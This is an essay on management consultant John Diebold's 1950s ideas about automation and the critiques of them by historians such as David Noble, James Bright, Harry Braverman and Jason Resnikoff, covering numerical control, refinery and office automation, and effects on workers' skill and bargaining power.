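# Criticisms of John Diebold's Ideas About Automation, and His Legacy in Debates About Technology and Work

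## What Diebold argued about automation

John Diebold (1926–2005) was an American management consultant whose 1952 book, *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory*, helped give the word "automation" its modern meaning. He told business leaders that machines that corrected their own errors would change how firms made goods and handled information, and that managers should plan for the change. Historians and labor writers have since criticized this outlook, disputing what automation's promoters believed about machine design, the quality of work and the supply of jobs. Most of them criticize the promoters in general and mention Diebold only in passing.

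Diebold first saw self-correcting machinery as a Merchant Marine midshipman during the Second World War, in the crude controls of his ship's anti-aircraft guns, according to SNAC's *John Diebold, 1926-2005*, a biography taken from the guide to his papers at Harvard. At Harvard Business School he led an eight-man student team whose report, "Making the Automatic Factory a Reality", contained designs for a fully automatic piston plant. At the time, an "automatic factory" meant one in which machines made, moved and inspected the product with few or no production workers. At his professors' suggestion he consulted the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener. The book came out a year after he graduated, when he was working as a junior consultant. His employer fired him for advocating the use of computers, according to Beck's encyclopedia entry, *Diebold, John Theurer*, and in 1954 he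 opened his own firm, John Diebold & Associates.

### Feedback control

The gun controls worked by feedback, in which a machine measures its own output and corrects its action. In *Automation*, the economist Clyde Dankert (1956) gives James Watt's steam-engine governor as an early example. Two weighted balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again, so nobody has to adjust it by hand.

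Engineers call this a closed loop. Ross Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, a doctoral thesis on the history of industrial control, divides such a system into a sensor, a comparator and an effector. In the governor, the balls sense the speed, the setting of the linkage fixes the speed the operator wants, and the valve acts on the difference. If each correction overshoots, the machine swings back and forth more and more violently, and mathematicians in the 1940s showed that this danger exists in feedback systems generally. Designers therefore had to analyze a system as a whole before they could trust it with anything dangerous.

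A machine can be automatic without any of this. For example, a device that moves engine blocks from one drill to the next at fixed intervals will keep moving them after a drill breaks.

### Redesign instead of mechanization

Oil refineries already used automatic control around 1950. Liquids flow through pipes without being carried, and instruments can measure a temperature and adjust a valve. The Harvard students asked whether a factory could make separate objects, such as pistons, in the same way. According to a library abstract of BusinessWeek's *How a Robot Factory Would Work* (1951), they found this difficult because existing machines were not flexible enough to handle a group of functions and some product designs were unsuitable.

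Diebold's main argument grows out of those obstacles. If the machines are too rigid and the product has the wrong shape, adding motors and conveyors piecemeal will not produce an automatic factory. Manufacturers have to change the product, the machines and the order of operations together. Diebold built this idea into his definition of automation in the preface to the 1952 book. He used the word for both automatic operation and the process of making things automatic. The second meaning included the redesign of products and processes, the theory of communication and control, and the design of machinery.

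A British machine of the period shows what redesign could involve. Workers normally wired the parts of a radio together by hand, a fiddly job that is very hard to mechanize. The engineer John Sargrove redesigned the radio to avoid most of this wiring. His Electronic Circuit Making Equipment, which Hamilton dates to 1948, formed much of the circuit directly on a moulded plate. The press hailed it as an automatic factory, but it failed. Hamilton considers it too ambitious for its time, as he does a transfer machine that Morris Motors acquired in 1923. Redesign on this scale carried a risk that piecemeal mechanization did not, because a firm had to commit to the whole system before it knew whether any part of it would be profitable.

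Diebold applied the same reasoning to offices, where his firm built its reputation. In 1961 it helped connect the branches of the Bowery Savings Bank in New York. As Beck describes it, the new system linked the account records so that any teller could see a deposit or withdrawal at once. Customers could then bank at any branch. Mechanizing the bookkeeping alone would only have helped each branch post entries to its own ledgers faster. Diebold had in mind gains like this one, which changed the service as well as speeding up the clerical work.

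### A task for managers

By this argument, automation cannot be left to engineers. A production engineer can order a better drill but usually has no authority to alter the product, merge two departments or close a line while the firm rebuilds it. Those decisions belong to general management. According to SNAC, Diebold set up his firm to concentrate on the management and business decisions that new technology required, though much of its early work was more modest and involved helping clients choose among the few computer programming firms that existed. Diebold still emphasized management in 1964, when he titled a collection of his papers *Beyond Automation: Managerial Problems of an Exploding Technology*.

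Diebold had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he sold the advice. But he believed in the technology before the firm existed, and his previous employer had fired him for advocating the use of computers. An argument addressed to managers tends to leave open what part workers and their unions should have in the redesign, and later critics pressed hard on that point.

Diebold argued for planning at the national level as well as within firms. He was the first witness at the congressional hearings on automation in 1955, and he testified again in 1960 before a subcommittee of the Joint Economic Committee. According to Beck's summary of the 1960 testimony, he urged a national policy to promote technological developments and use them effectively, and warned that the United States would otherwise lose its economic leadership. This testimony bears on what critics later said of him, because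 someone who thought automation would arrive whatever anyone did would have had little reason to ask Congress for a policy. Diebold seems to have held the weaker view that a country or company could decline to automate but would then fall behind.

### What he expected for workers

The available account of Diebold's view on jobs is also a later summary. Beck writes that Diebold thought the fear of mass unemployment was unwarranted because producing advanced technology would create new and better jobs. In this condensed form, the claim covers both the number of jobs and their quality, but leaves open whether the people who lost the old jobs would get the new ones.

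In 1956, Dankert set out reasoning that many optimists of the period shared. His forecasts should not be attributed to Diebold, but they show what the optimistic case depended on. Dankert distinguished displacement from unemployment, since a worker whose task is taken over by a machine may move to another part of the same plant or immediately find a job with another company. He expected a great deal of displacement but no general shortage of work. He did expect serious unemployment in particular towns, because people cannot easily move to where the jobs are, and he thought that employers, unions and sometimes the government would have to help those workers find new jobs.

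Diebold predicted that machines would take over the simpler judgments, that many unskilled and semi-skilled jobs would disappear, and that many of the new jobs would require skilled people. He quoted a saying of the time that the man who pushed a hand truck today might be an electronic engineer tomorrow, but added that this would require far more retraining than American industry offered.

Leisure was the other expected benefit. Dankert saw good reason to expect the working week to fall to 35 hours within about a decade, in some cases worked over four days. But American factory workers still averaged about 41 hours a week in 1966.

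### Where the word came from

Diebold did not claim to have coined "automation", though writers often credit him with it. "I don't claim to have invented the word, just the use of it," he told a Harvard biographer. Legit Reviews' *The Father of ‘Automation’ Dies At 79* reprinted the remark when he died. He used the word as a shorter form of "automatization" and acknowledged that Delmar Harder of the Ford Motor Company had used it before him.

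In April 1947 Harder, Ford's vice president for manufacturing, organized an Automation Department to find cheap, reliable ways of moving parts from one operation to the next. *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013) quotes the historian David Hounshell on Harder's terms. Each device had to cost less than $3,000, which was 10 to 15 percent more than an average car worker earned in a year, and it had to pay for itself within a year. Hounshell concludes that, in practice, every device had to eliminate at least one worker.

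A device that cost close to the limit had to save somewhat more than one worker's annual wages to recover its cost in time. The company decided what to build by how much labor it would save.

Ford's managers also worried about strikes in these years. Hounshell (1999), in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*, recounts how they tried to make the company less vulnerable to a militant workforce. They wanted the huge River Rouge plant near Detroit to supply no more than half of the company's needs for any component, and they put new plants in Buffalo and Cleveland although their own studies found that Detroit would be cheaper. These decisions about where to put factories show that the managers around Harder were willing to pay for protection against strikes, but they do not show that he chose his devices to weaken the union.

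The date of Harder's department is more certain than whether he coined the word. The computer scientist David Hemmendinger reviewed the published accounts for a mailing list of computing historians. He found several that named Harder as the originator, but none that documented the moment he coined the word or dated his use of it before 1946. The earliest printed example in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from the trade magazine *American Machinist* of 21 October 1948. Dankert thought that Diebold came up with the word independently, but apparently after Harder. Harder's department was using the word in 1947, and Diebold gave it a wider meaning in 1952.

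The widening of the word's meaning has caused much confusion. At Ford, "automation" referred to the automatic handling of parts between machines, which need not involve feedback. Diebold used it for the design of whole production or office processes that run and correct themselves. Its meaning was widening further by the time the public took it up in 1953 and 1954, and Dankert complained that people tended to apply it to every kind of technological change. An argument about "automation" in the 1950s might therefore concern a conveyor that had to replace a worker within the year or a refinery that had hardly any production workers to begin with. Ford's payback rule is good evidence about automation in Harder's sense, but it cannot by itself show what Diebold was recommending. A manager who had read Diebold could still apply Harder's test.

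### The claims that critics attack

Critics have mostly objected to three of Diebold's beliefs. One is that automation follows from technical progress, so engineering more or less dictates the form it takes in a factory. The strong version of this belief is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Diebold does not fit the strong version well, because he insisted on planning and left managers a great deal to decide. But he gave them much less reason to ask whether the technology itself could have developed differently, and the subtitle of his 1969 collection, *Technology as an Agent of Social Change*, presents technology as the cause.

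Another belief is that automation improves work, because machines take the dull and dangerous tasks and leave people with more skilled ones. Critics answer with evidence from shops and offices where jobs became narrower or faster. The remaining belief is that the economy will absorb the workers automation displaces. A person can accept this claim and reject the one about better work, since displaced machinists may all find new jobs that are worse than their old ones.

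Critics call these claims together the "automation ideology", the belief that replacing human labor with machines is inevitable, neutral and good for everyone. They call a belief ideological when it presents a decision that serves one group as a fact everyone must accept. Suppose a company picks one machine over another because it gives managers more control over the shop floor, then describes the purchase as the next step in technical progress. Described that way, the purchase no longer looks like a decision anyone could dispute. Critics would call this ideological even if the managers sincerely believe it and the machine is a good one. To support the charge, a critic has to show that managers had a workable alternative and rejected it for reasons of power as well as cost. The historian David Noble tried to show this in *Forces of Production* (1984).

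## David Noble's case that automation was a choice made by managers

In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, Noble (2011) argues that numerical control succeeded in American factories after the Second World War largely because of military money, the ambitions of university engineers and managers' wish to take control of production from skilled machinists. Numerical control uses coded instructions, usually prepared away from the shop floor, to direct machine tools, which are the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal to shape. Engineers of the 1940s knew several ways to make these tools run automatically, and Noble rejects the usual explanation that the successful method worked better or cost less than its rivals.

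Noble argues against technological determinism. He grants that energy and matter limit what engineers can build. Within those limits, he writes, technology "merely consists of an evolving range of possibilities from which people choose". People with money and authority make most of the choices, and everyone else encounters the finished machine as a given. Noble therefore looks for machines that were rejected and asks who rejected them and why, rather than assuming that the machine that survived was the best.

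### One part, two methods

John Parsons, whose Michigan company made helicopter rotor blades, came to numerical control because the metal templates laid across the blades to check their curve were hard to make accurately. As Noble describes it, a layout man at first plotted 17 points along a two-foot curve and joined them by hand, and workers cut and filed the metal to the line. Some templates were wrong by two hundredths of an inch. In the late 1940s Parsons's engineers used IBM calculating machines to work out 200 points instead. An operator drilled a hole at each point, and the layout man filed off the small ridges left between the holes. The tolerance narrowed from nine thousandths of an inch with 17 points to one thousandth with 200.

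The operator no longer had to judge the curve. He followed a list of numbers, and Parsons's chief engineer, Frank Stulen, recalled that the company could hire cheaper workers to do it. Full numerical control also removes the need for someone to read the list. A part programmer works from the drawing and writes the path of the cutting tool in code, usually with a computer to fill in the points between. A control unit reads the code from punched or magnetic tape and drives the motors that move the table and the cutter. The operator clamps the metal in place and watches. Most of the knowledge of how to make the template has moved to the office, where the programmer has to state in mathematical terms what a machinist did largely by sight, sound and feel.

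In record-playback, a machinist on the shop floor reads the same drawing and cuts the first template by hand. As the machinist works, devices on the machine turn its movements into electrical signals, and a recorder stores them on tape. When the tape plays back, the motors repeat those movements on a fresh piece of metal. Nobody has to describe the job mathematically. The tape also preserves adjustments the machinist makes without thinking, such as allowing for a tool that is wearing down. If the company changes the shape of the blade, a machinist has to make a new recording. General Electric demonstrated a system of this kind in 1947 that reproduced the recorded motions to within a thousandth of an inch.

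Record-playback's promoters, however, expected firms to hire less skilled people to run the later copies. Harry Palmer, a manager on the General Electric project, described the technology as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Noble argues only that making the tapes called on skills machinists already had, so they and their unions might have kept that work, and managers would have struggled to present it as a new kind of office job. He admits that this is speculation.

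### Why numerical control won

In June 1949 the Air Force gave Parsons a $200,000 contract to build an automatic milling machine. It wanted wing sections for new high-speed aircraft with the stiffening built into the skin, which could hardly be cut by conventional methods. Noble argues that the Air Force had helped create this need by preferring heavily equipped aircraft with small engines, so that designers had to save weight in the structure. Soviet designers chose larger engines and simpler aircraft. According to figures Noble obtained from Leon Trilling, an aeronautical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the ratio of engine thrust to weight was 0.5 for the Soviet MiG-15 and 0.3 for the American F-80. The comparison shows that the Air Force had a choice of aircraft, though the aircraft it chose did require machines that could do more than a machinist could by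 hand.

Parsons hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory to supply the control unit. He wanted a machine that would make a series of separate plunging cuts and leave some filing for a worker, as with the templates. The laboratory's engineers wanted the cutter to move continuously in three dimensions, which took far more computing. One reason was that the laboratory was looking for applications for Whirlwind, an expensive general-purpose computer it was building and the Navy was tired of paying for. The laboratory's director, Gordon Brown, wrote to an MIT official that Parsons's problem "affords us a wonderful opportunity to carry forward the basic research" of two of his engineers. Within half a year MIT had taken charge of the project, and Parsons later had no part in it. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, an earlier article by Noble, put military spending on the development of numerical control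 at $62 million between 1949 and 1959.

The Air Force was not united behind numerical control. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for it, spent much of 1951 arguing for record-playback. He thought that numerical commands suited jobs needing no more than 100 commands a minute, whereas MIT's milling machine was using 15,000, and that recording would be cheaper because it did not require a high-speed computer. General Electric sold one complete record-playback system, to the machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis, in a deal the Air Force arranged. The system was soon converted to numerical control, with a computer producing the tapes.

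Noble relies heavily on what General Electric's engineers told him about the managers' motives. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications, said that numerical control shifted control of the machine to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" John Dutcher remembered Bethlehem Steel complaining that its operators would finish only a certain number of steel rolls a day, such as eight, whatever the company did. He designed an automatic grinding machine to break the limit, and said that record-playback could not have done this. General Electric's management was combative toward labor generally. In 1946 the company's president, Charles E. Wilson, summed up the problems of the United States as "Russia abroad, labor at home".

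These engineers were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and they also gave Noble technical reasons. Customers had complained that the system copied any error in the template it traced, and that its roughly 200 electronic tubes made it too complicated for a workshop. It could not yet play a tape back faster than the tape had been recorded. General Electric also sold only to machine-tool builders, and Palmer believed that the firms using the tools would have wanted record-playback if they had known about it. The interviews establish that managers disliked depending on machinists, but not that record-playback would have succeeded if managers had felt differently.

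The best evidence of motive concerns another machine, the Specialmatic, a form of numerical control that the engineer F. P. Caruthers developed in the late 1950s. The operator programmed it at the machine with a set of punched steel keys and set the cutting speeds with dials. L. A. Leifer, an engineer at the Gisholt machine-tool company, listed among its "unfavorable features" that it left these decisions to the set-up man and the operator. He wrote that the system "does not contribute to close production control by management". Control was not his only concern, since he also thought that tape saved set-up time. Gisholt eventually abandoned the Specialmatic. The unions also missed their chance. In 1960 Caruthers urged an official of the United Auto Workers to demand the machine, without success.

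Noble is also suspicious of how much effort went into saving labor. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984) he cited a study in which direct labor made up about 10 percent of production costs in metalworking, while 80 percent of engineering effort went into reducing it. The imbalance fits his account of managers, but it could also come from engineers who simply enjoyed hard problems, and his own book describes many of them. Harley Shaiken, a former machinist then at MIT, blamed both groups. His example, reported in a 1985 review essay in The New York Review of Books, was an integrated manufacturing system that Caterpillar Tractor bought in 1971. The company took four years to get it working, and for several years afterwards it was out of order 60 to 80 percent of the time.

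### The promoters, and Diebold among them

The leading promoters in Noble's chapter on the automatic factory are Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, two young Canadians who had worked on wartime radar. Their article "Machines Without Men", published in *Fortune* in November 1946, described a shop floor "barren of men", with a few technicians at central control panels. Instruments would gather information, computers would process it, and control units would use feedback to keep the machines accurate. Leaver and Brown wanted designers to build flexible machines around functions such as cutting or moving, instead of a special machine for each product. Diebold shared their impatience with piecemeal mechanization, but he also wanted manufacturers to redesign the product.

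Leaver and Brown's promises to workers resemble Diebold's, including the stress on retraining. They thought that the automatic devices then in use were reducing the worker to "an unskilled and tradeless nonentity", and that fuller automation would reverse this by turning production workers into technicians. They expected waves of temporary unemployment, and proposed training, higher wages and a working week of two or three days. They appealed to employers more bluntly than Diebold does in anything Noble quotes, pointing out that machines work around the clock and never ask for a raise.

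Leaver, one of the two men who had promoted the factory without workers, rejected punched numerical tape as too expensive and complex. He instead built a record-playback lathe, which he first demonstrated in 1947. This method needed a machinist to make the tape. Enthusiasm for the automatic factory evidently did not lead straight to numerical control. Leaver's company had started with $10,000 in capital, and its system had no success against a rival backed by the Air Force.

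Diebold appears only briefly in *Forces of Production*. The index lists him on pages 161, 165 and 248 but omits pages 87 and 90. In a footnote on page 87, Noble corrects him for crediting two early control systems to the wrong men. On page 90, Noble cites him and *Business Week* for the claim that a numerically controlled lathe built by the Arma Corporation could finish in four minutes a part that took a skilled machinist thirty.

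In his account of General Electric's record-playback system, Noble credits Diebold with seeing its commercial potential at once (p. 161). Diebold called record-playback "a very good solution" for short production runs, and was impressed that it could bring automatic operation to the job shop, a workshop that makes small batches to order. But he also had reservations (p. 165). He did not think that copying hand motions on machines designed for a human operator was "the most fruitful use of control technology". He wanted entirely new kinds of machinery, and did not consider automation complete until machines also did the set-up, materials handling, inspection and assembly.

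Noble introduces this second passage with the words "John Diebold concurred", just after reporting that visitors to General Electric preferred instructions taken from a drawing to the motions of an individual operator. This placement makes Diebold look like another ally of managers trying to end their dependence on machinists. But Diebold's reason concerns machinery and follows from his general argument for redesign. It would also count against early numerical control, since MIT fitted its controls to an existing type of milling machine. A critic can fairly say that Diebold, in the lines Noble quotes, sets out to automate one task after another without asking what the people doing them knew, but this is far from evidence that he wanted to weaken those people.

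The two men disagree more directly about labor resistance on page 248. Diebold predicted that it would be perhaps the most pressing problem automation would bring businessmen. Noble calls the general belief in labor resistance mistaken. He cites a University of Michigan study that found more resistance among middle managers than among unions, and an MIT study in which firms reported no resistance from workers to numerical control. Yet he also quotes a 1964 report in the advertising journal *Printers' Ink* that many companies had gone without numerical control rather than risk strikes and trouble with their workers. Diebold seems to have been right that the prospect of resistance would worry businessmen, even if it was rarer than they feared.

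### The refineries

Workers had a different experience in oil refineries, where automatic control arrived earlier than in metalworking. Noble takes his employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | All refinery employees | Production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 145,800 | 113,800 |
| 1957 | 153,900 | 112,500 |
| 1964 | 113,900 | 81,900 |

Production jobs fell by 28 percent over the whole period, nearly all of it after 1957. Subtracting production jobs from total employment leaves about 32,000 other employees in both 1947 and 1964. These figures do not support a trade journal's prediction that refineries would need at least one extra technical person for every operator they lost.

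The national figures cannot separate the effect of computers from that of the companies' other changes. The timing broadly fits the arrival of computers. Texaco installed the first digital computer designed for plant control in 1959, at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and five years later the industry had about a hundred in use or on order. But refineries had already been adding automatic instruments and other new equipment for years. Humble Oil cut the workforce at its refinery in Baytown, also in Texas, from 6,752 in 1948 to 3,816 in 1962, a period that began 11 years before Texaco installed its computer.

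The strikes give clearer evidence about power. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers struck American Oil over job security in 1959. The strike lasted half a year and failed because the union could not shut the plants. Supervisors again kept refineries running during strikes against Mobil, Gulf and Shell in the early 1960s. Shell's Houston refinery ran at nearly full capacity in 1962, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs. By 1964 the *Oil and Gas Journal* was reporting that automation had "disarmed" the union.

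None of this proves that oil companies bought the equipment to win strikes. Noble describes their motives as a mixture of economics, engineering enthusiasm and politics. The companies did have some choice about how to use computers. In the first systems, the computer printed advice and an operator made the adjustments, while later systems adjusted the valves directly. But Noble identifies no rejected alternative in refining comparable to record-playback, so the refinery case is better evidence of how automatic control affected workers' bargaining power than of why managers chose it.

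### Numerical control in use

Managers who bought numerical control to be free of skilled workers were often disappointed. Noble describes programming mistakes, electronic faults, and rough castings that no programmer could have allowed for. John Glavin operated a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania. A programming error once moved the table while the drill was seven inches inside a hole. The two-pound drill flew fifty feet down the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. Glavin decided to learn to read the tapes, although the company said operators did not need to.

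Some firms responded by raising the pay and job grade of the operators they had expected to replace with cheaper ones. A government installation asked 49 machinists to train on the new machines, and only two volunteered, reluctantly. The installation gave both volunteers white jackets, tiled the floor and kept the place spotless, and several other machinists then asked to join.

General Electric, which used its plants to test the automation equipment it sold, had similar trouble at its aircraft engine works in Lynn, Massachusetts. Noble describes the plant's disputes over pay rates, its production problems and then its Pilot Program, which he classes as job enrichment, an attempt to give workers more varied and responsible jobs. In his account, the new machinery at Lynn became entangled with how the company graded jobs, organized the shop and divided authority. The company would have had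 little reason to enrich these jobs if the tape had taken over all the skill. The Pilot Program is therefore evidence against the idea that numerical control automatically deskills workers, whatever managers hoped for when they bought it.

### Replies to Noble

Most historians who reviewed the book admired it. Misa (2011) surveys the reviews in *David F. Noble*, a memorial essay by a former student. Carroll Pursell predicted that the book would become a classic. The labor historian David Brody shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor but was harsher. He saw a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted, and complained of Noble's dogmatism. Merritt Roe Smith praised the research but thought that Noble favored social and political explanations of innovation and neglected economic ones. Smith's objection matters most for Noble's central claim. To show that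 managers gave up a cheaper method for the sake of control, Noble would need to compare the costs of the two methods over years of ordinary production, but record-playback never got that far at General Electric.

The journalist James Fallows called the book convincing as social history, but in The New York Review of Books in December 1984 he said he was far less persuaded by its implication that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. He was replying to a letter from B. Kuttner, president of the Michigan firm Computer Tool and Die Systems. Kuttner wrote that the typical user of numerical control was a job shop with fewer than fifty employees, which found it practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. In such shops the machinist worked out how to cut the part and also ran the machine. Kuttner had never seen a switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in control,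 and called the result "the opposite of deskilling". He conceded that aerospace companies did separate programming from cutting.

Kuttner had a business interest in the technology and was writing about the book from memory. His figures were also shaky. He claimed that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, most of them tiny. Fallows answered with a 1983 trade survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the machines. But those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Fallows noted that the smallest shops were increasing their share as prices fell, and acknowledged that Kuttner's description might become more typical. In a shop where the machinist writes the program, numerical control leaves the knowledge with the machinist,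 roughly as record-playback would have.

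## Labor historians on what automation did to work

Kuttner and Noble were arguing about machine shops, but James Bright of Harvard Business School had already looked at a wider range of industries. Beginning in 1954, he studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, a bakery, an oil refinery, a fertilizer plant and a small coal mine, and he published the results in 1958 as *Automation and Management*. Bright wrote for managers and from their point of view, which makes his findings on skill harder for automation's promoters to dismiss.

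### Skill in highly automatic plants

In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957), Bright argued that factories had degrees of automation and that there was no such thing as an "automatic" factory. He divided machinery into 17 levels and placed every operation in each plant on that scale. Harry Braverman summarizes Bright's findings in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

| Levels | Who or what controls the work | Skill the operator needs |
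|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker, using hands, hand tools or powered tools | Rises |
| 5–8 | A mechanical control that still depends on the worker | Some skills rise, but the total falls |
| 9–11 | An external control, with the machine at least signaling its needs | Most skills fall |
| 12–17 | The machine, which adjusts its own action | Falls sharply, in some respects to nothing |

Bright illustrated the pattern with a metalworker. Someone who shapes metal with a file needs dexterity. Someone who uses a powered tool must also know how to adjust and direct it, and so becomes a machinist. Once a mechanical control guides the tool, the employer often needs only a machine operator, who mainly loads the work, watches and inspects. At the highest levels, instruments check the product and feed corrections back into the machine, and any operator who remains is "a sort of watchman".

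The highest levels on Bright's scale of mechanization use the feedback control that Diebold valued. Diebold expected many of the new jobs to require skilled people, but Bright found that operators contributed least where the machinery came closest to correcting itself.

Bright found that automated plants needed skilled workers to repair the machines, but usually only a few. One plant had a maintenance crew of 700, including 80 electricians, and its engineer needed only three or four electronics repairmen on each shift. Some plants, however, enlarged their maintenance staffs substantially. When Bright presented his conclusions to industrial audiences, they strongly challenged him only on maintenance.

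Pay could fall as well. Herbert Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, quotes Bright's warning that a company's own job evaluation would often rate the automated job as worth less than the old one. But Bright's scale covers only people working in the plant, not the engineers at the firms that built the equipment, so it cannot show whether automation lowered skill in the economy as a whole.

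Braverman, a Marxist writer, used Bright's findings to support an argument about management. He argued that employers separate "conception from execution", so that one group of people plans the work and another carries it out. His main example is Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management. Beginning in 1880, Taylor spent 26 years testing how best to cut metal. He worked with twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination. He did not need automatic machinery to make his machinists follow instructions instead of their own judgment.

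Braverman thought that later machinery extended the same policy. In shops that worked steel plate, layout work lost skill in stages. The layout man originally read the blueprint and marked on the plate where to cut, drill and bend. Larger shops first handed the repetitive marking to lower-paid "markers", without introducing a new machine. In the 1950s, shops began projecting the drawing onto the steel at full size, so the layout man only had to focus the projector and trace the lines. With numerical control, the plate went straight to a torch guided by tape, and the man who used to guide the torch lost his skill too.

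He did not blame the machines. He argued that a small group of workers could run a highly automatic factory if they all learned the engineering and shared the routine tasks, but that employers had no interest in organizing work that way.

Braverman is less convincing on chemical plants, which optimists often cited as the best case for automation. The industrial sociologist Joan Woodward thought that operators there used conceptual skill because they continuously absorbed and acted on much information, although employers hired them at semi-skilled rates. Braverman replied that employers normally reward intellectual skill, so the low pay probably meant that the job required little of it. But pay also depends on bargaining power, which refinery workers were losing in these years. One operator complained that his supervisor seemed to think "you could train a bunch of chimps" to do the job, but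 the supervisor may have been wrong.

### Automation as an argument

Jason Resnikoff, a labor historian and former organizer for the United Auto Workers, makes a more radical criticism in *Labor's End* (2022), which treats automation as an ideology instead of a technology. Managers, journalists and union officials applied the word to transfer machines, computers and even the power tools of slaughterhouse workers. In *Jason Resnikoff's essay on QWERTY & the Neuter Keyboard* (2021), he told the historian Rosemary Feurer that he could find no major material difference between "automation" and what earlier generations had called mechanization.

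Resnikoff argues that the word "automation" expressed a belief about freedom. *The Misanthropic Sublime*, the 2019 dissertation on which his book is based, contrasts two American ideas of work. Classical liberals had thought a free citizen was someone who owned property and worked it for himself. After the Second World War, many Americans came to see work as mere survival and freedom as release from it. People who believed this had little reason to fight over who controlled the workplace, since they expected it to disappear. Resnikoff finds the belief among executives and union leaders, and in the New Left and the feminist movement. He thinks it led labor's own allies to accept worse conditions as necessary for progress.

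According to Resnikoff, the conditions they accepted included speedup, an increase in the work demanded of each worker in a given time. He told Feurer that where firms laid people off, other workers usually replaced them, "now working harder and under worse conditions than before". An autoworker of the 1950s said that automation had meant "unemployment and overwork". The Detroit autoworker and editor Charles Denby, in *Workers Battle Automation* (1960), likewise wrote that automation had not reduced the drudgery of labor in mines, mills or factories. Such testimony is good evidence of how these workers experienced the machines, but not of how common their experience was, and Denby was campaigning against automation.

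Resnikoff and the historian Salem Elzway examine the history of the concept of automation in their article "Whence Automation?" They discussed the article with the labor historian Nelson Lichtenstein in LaborOnline's *'Whence Automation'* (2024). Lichtenstein asked whether the promise of abundance had seduced the left in particular. Elzway cited Harry Bridges, the radical leader of the West Coast longshoremen, who at first resisted shipping containers but eventually embraced automation on the docks.

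But Bridges's union was paid to give up its most restrictive work rules, so it could have agreed without believing that work was about to end. Joseph Froomkin, who surveyed the research on automation for an encyclopedia in the 1960s, reports that employers had to put $29 million into a trust over five and a half years to buy out the rules. The money went to wage guarantees, early retirement and death benefits.

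Lichtenstein also asked whether personnel management had done more than machinery to intensify work, now that Walmart is a more typical employer than General Motors. If so, employers can make people work faster without mentioning automation.

### The office computer

Resnikoff gives Diebold a leading part in bringing computers into offices. In *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder* (Zócalo Public Square, 2021), he names Diebold first among the management theorists who hoped to build up the computer industry and profit from it. In the early 1950s, most people associated computers with research, and businesses had no obvious use for them. Resnikoff credits Diebold with introducing the idea that a computer could "handle" information, which had been clerks' work. He quotes Diebold's complaint that clerical procedures "have been designed largely in terms of human limitations".

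Resnikoff says employers, who were Diebold's customers, liked the idea because they were worried about growing payrolls and the prospect of unions among low-paid women. The quotation shows only that Diebold himself wanted to redesign office procedures around what a computer could do.

Offices still needed clerks after they installed computers. The machines processed records quickly but could not read paper forms, so clerks had to type the information on keypunch machines, which turned it into holes in cards or tape. The computer then processed the cards in batches. One manager of the period complained that his office had "just as many clerks and just as many key-punch operators as before". Mary Roberge, who worked for a Massachusetts insurance company, remembered an office with 20 female clerks for every male manager. The women stamped, punched and filed IBM cards, with no coffee breaks and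 strict limits on going to the bathroom. In 1959 she earned $47.50 a week.

By Resnikoff's figures, the number of clerical workers nationwide doubled from 4.5 million in 1947 to 9 million in 1956. This growth helps explain why employers wanted computers, but computers can have done little to cause it. As late as mid-1961 the United States had only 5,371 computers, 40 percent of which belonged to the military, according to Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts (2019) in *Automation Now and Then*.

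The number of clerks kept growing until the 1980s, but so did the paperwork. A company that handles three times as many documents with twice as many clerks needs less labor for each document. Froomkin adds that computers encouraged companies to move record-keeping from the factory floor to the front office, so some of the new office jobs replaced clerical jobs elsewhere. Resnikoff shows that computers did not abolish clerical work and often made it unpleasant. He has weaker evidence that computers increased the number of clerks offices needed.

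His later example of typing avoids this difficulty because the work moved from secretaries to managers. Male managers had long refused to type, which they considered women's work. By the 1980s the women's movement had undermined the idea that a secretary should act as an "office wife", and employers used the prestige of the desktop computer to persuade managers to type for themselves. A company could then report that it needed fewer secretaries, although its managers were now doing the typing.

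### An older story about Black workers

Resnikoff traces the idea that machines make certain people obsolete to nineteenth-century writing about Black Americans. Just before the Civil War, Thomas Ewbank, a former US Commissioner of Patents, argued that machinery would end slavery by taking over enslaved people's work. He assumed that this work was mindless by nature and that civilization had always required someone to do it. He also thought that Black people would need improving before they could have a place in an industrial society.

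Resnikoff calls this the myth of Black obsolescence. It was false even when Ewbank wrote, since around half of the Black men working in New Orleans at mid-century practiced skilled trades. But it was useful to employers, who gave Black workers the hardest jobs, called the work unskilled and paid little for it. In 1930 a foundry in Birmingham, Alabama, rearranged a mostly Black department along an assembly line. Hosea Hudson, a molder there, recalled that output quadrupled but wages did not keep pace.

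Resnikoff argues that after 1945 managers extended the same story to industrial workers in general. He has some direct evidence that the two ideas were connected. In the University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff*, he says he was surprised to find postwar progressives who argued that slavery had been necessary until modern machinery existed. Joseph Engelberger, who developed one of the first industrial robots, said that robots served the purpose now that people could not have slaves. None of this evidence concerns Diebold, and the resemblance between Ewbank's argument and Ford's does not prove that Ford's managers borrowed it.

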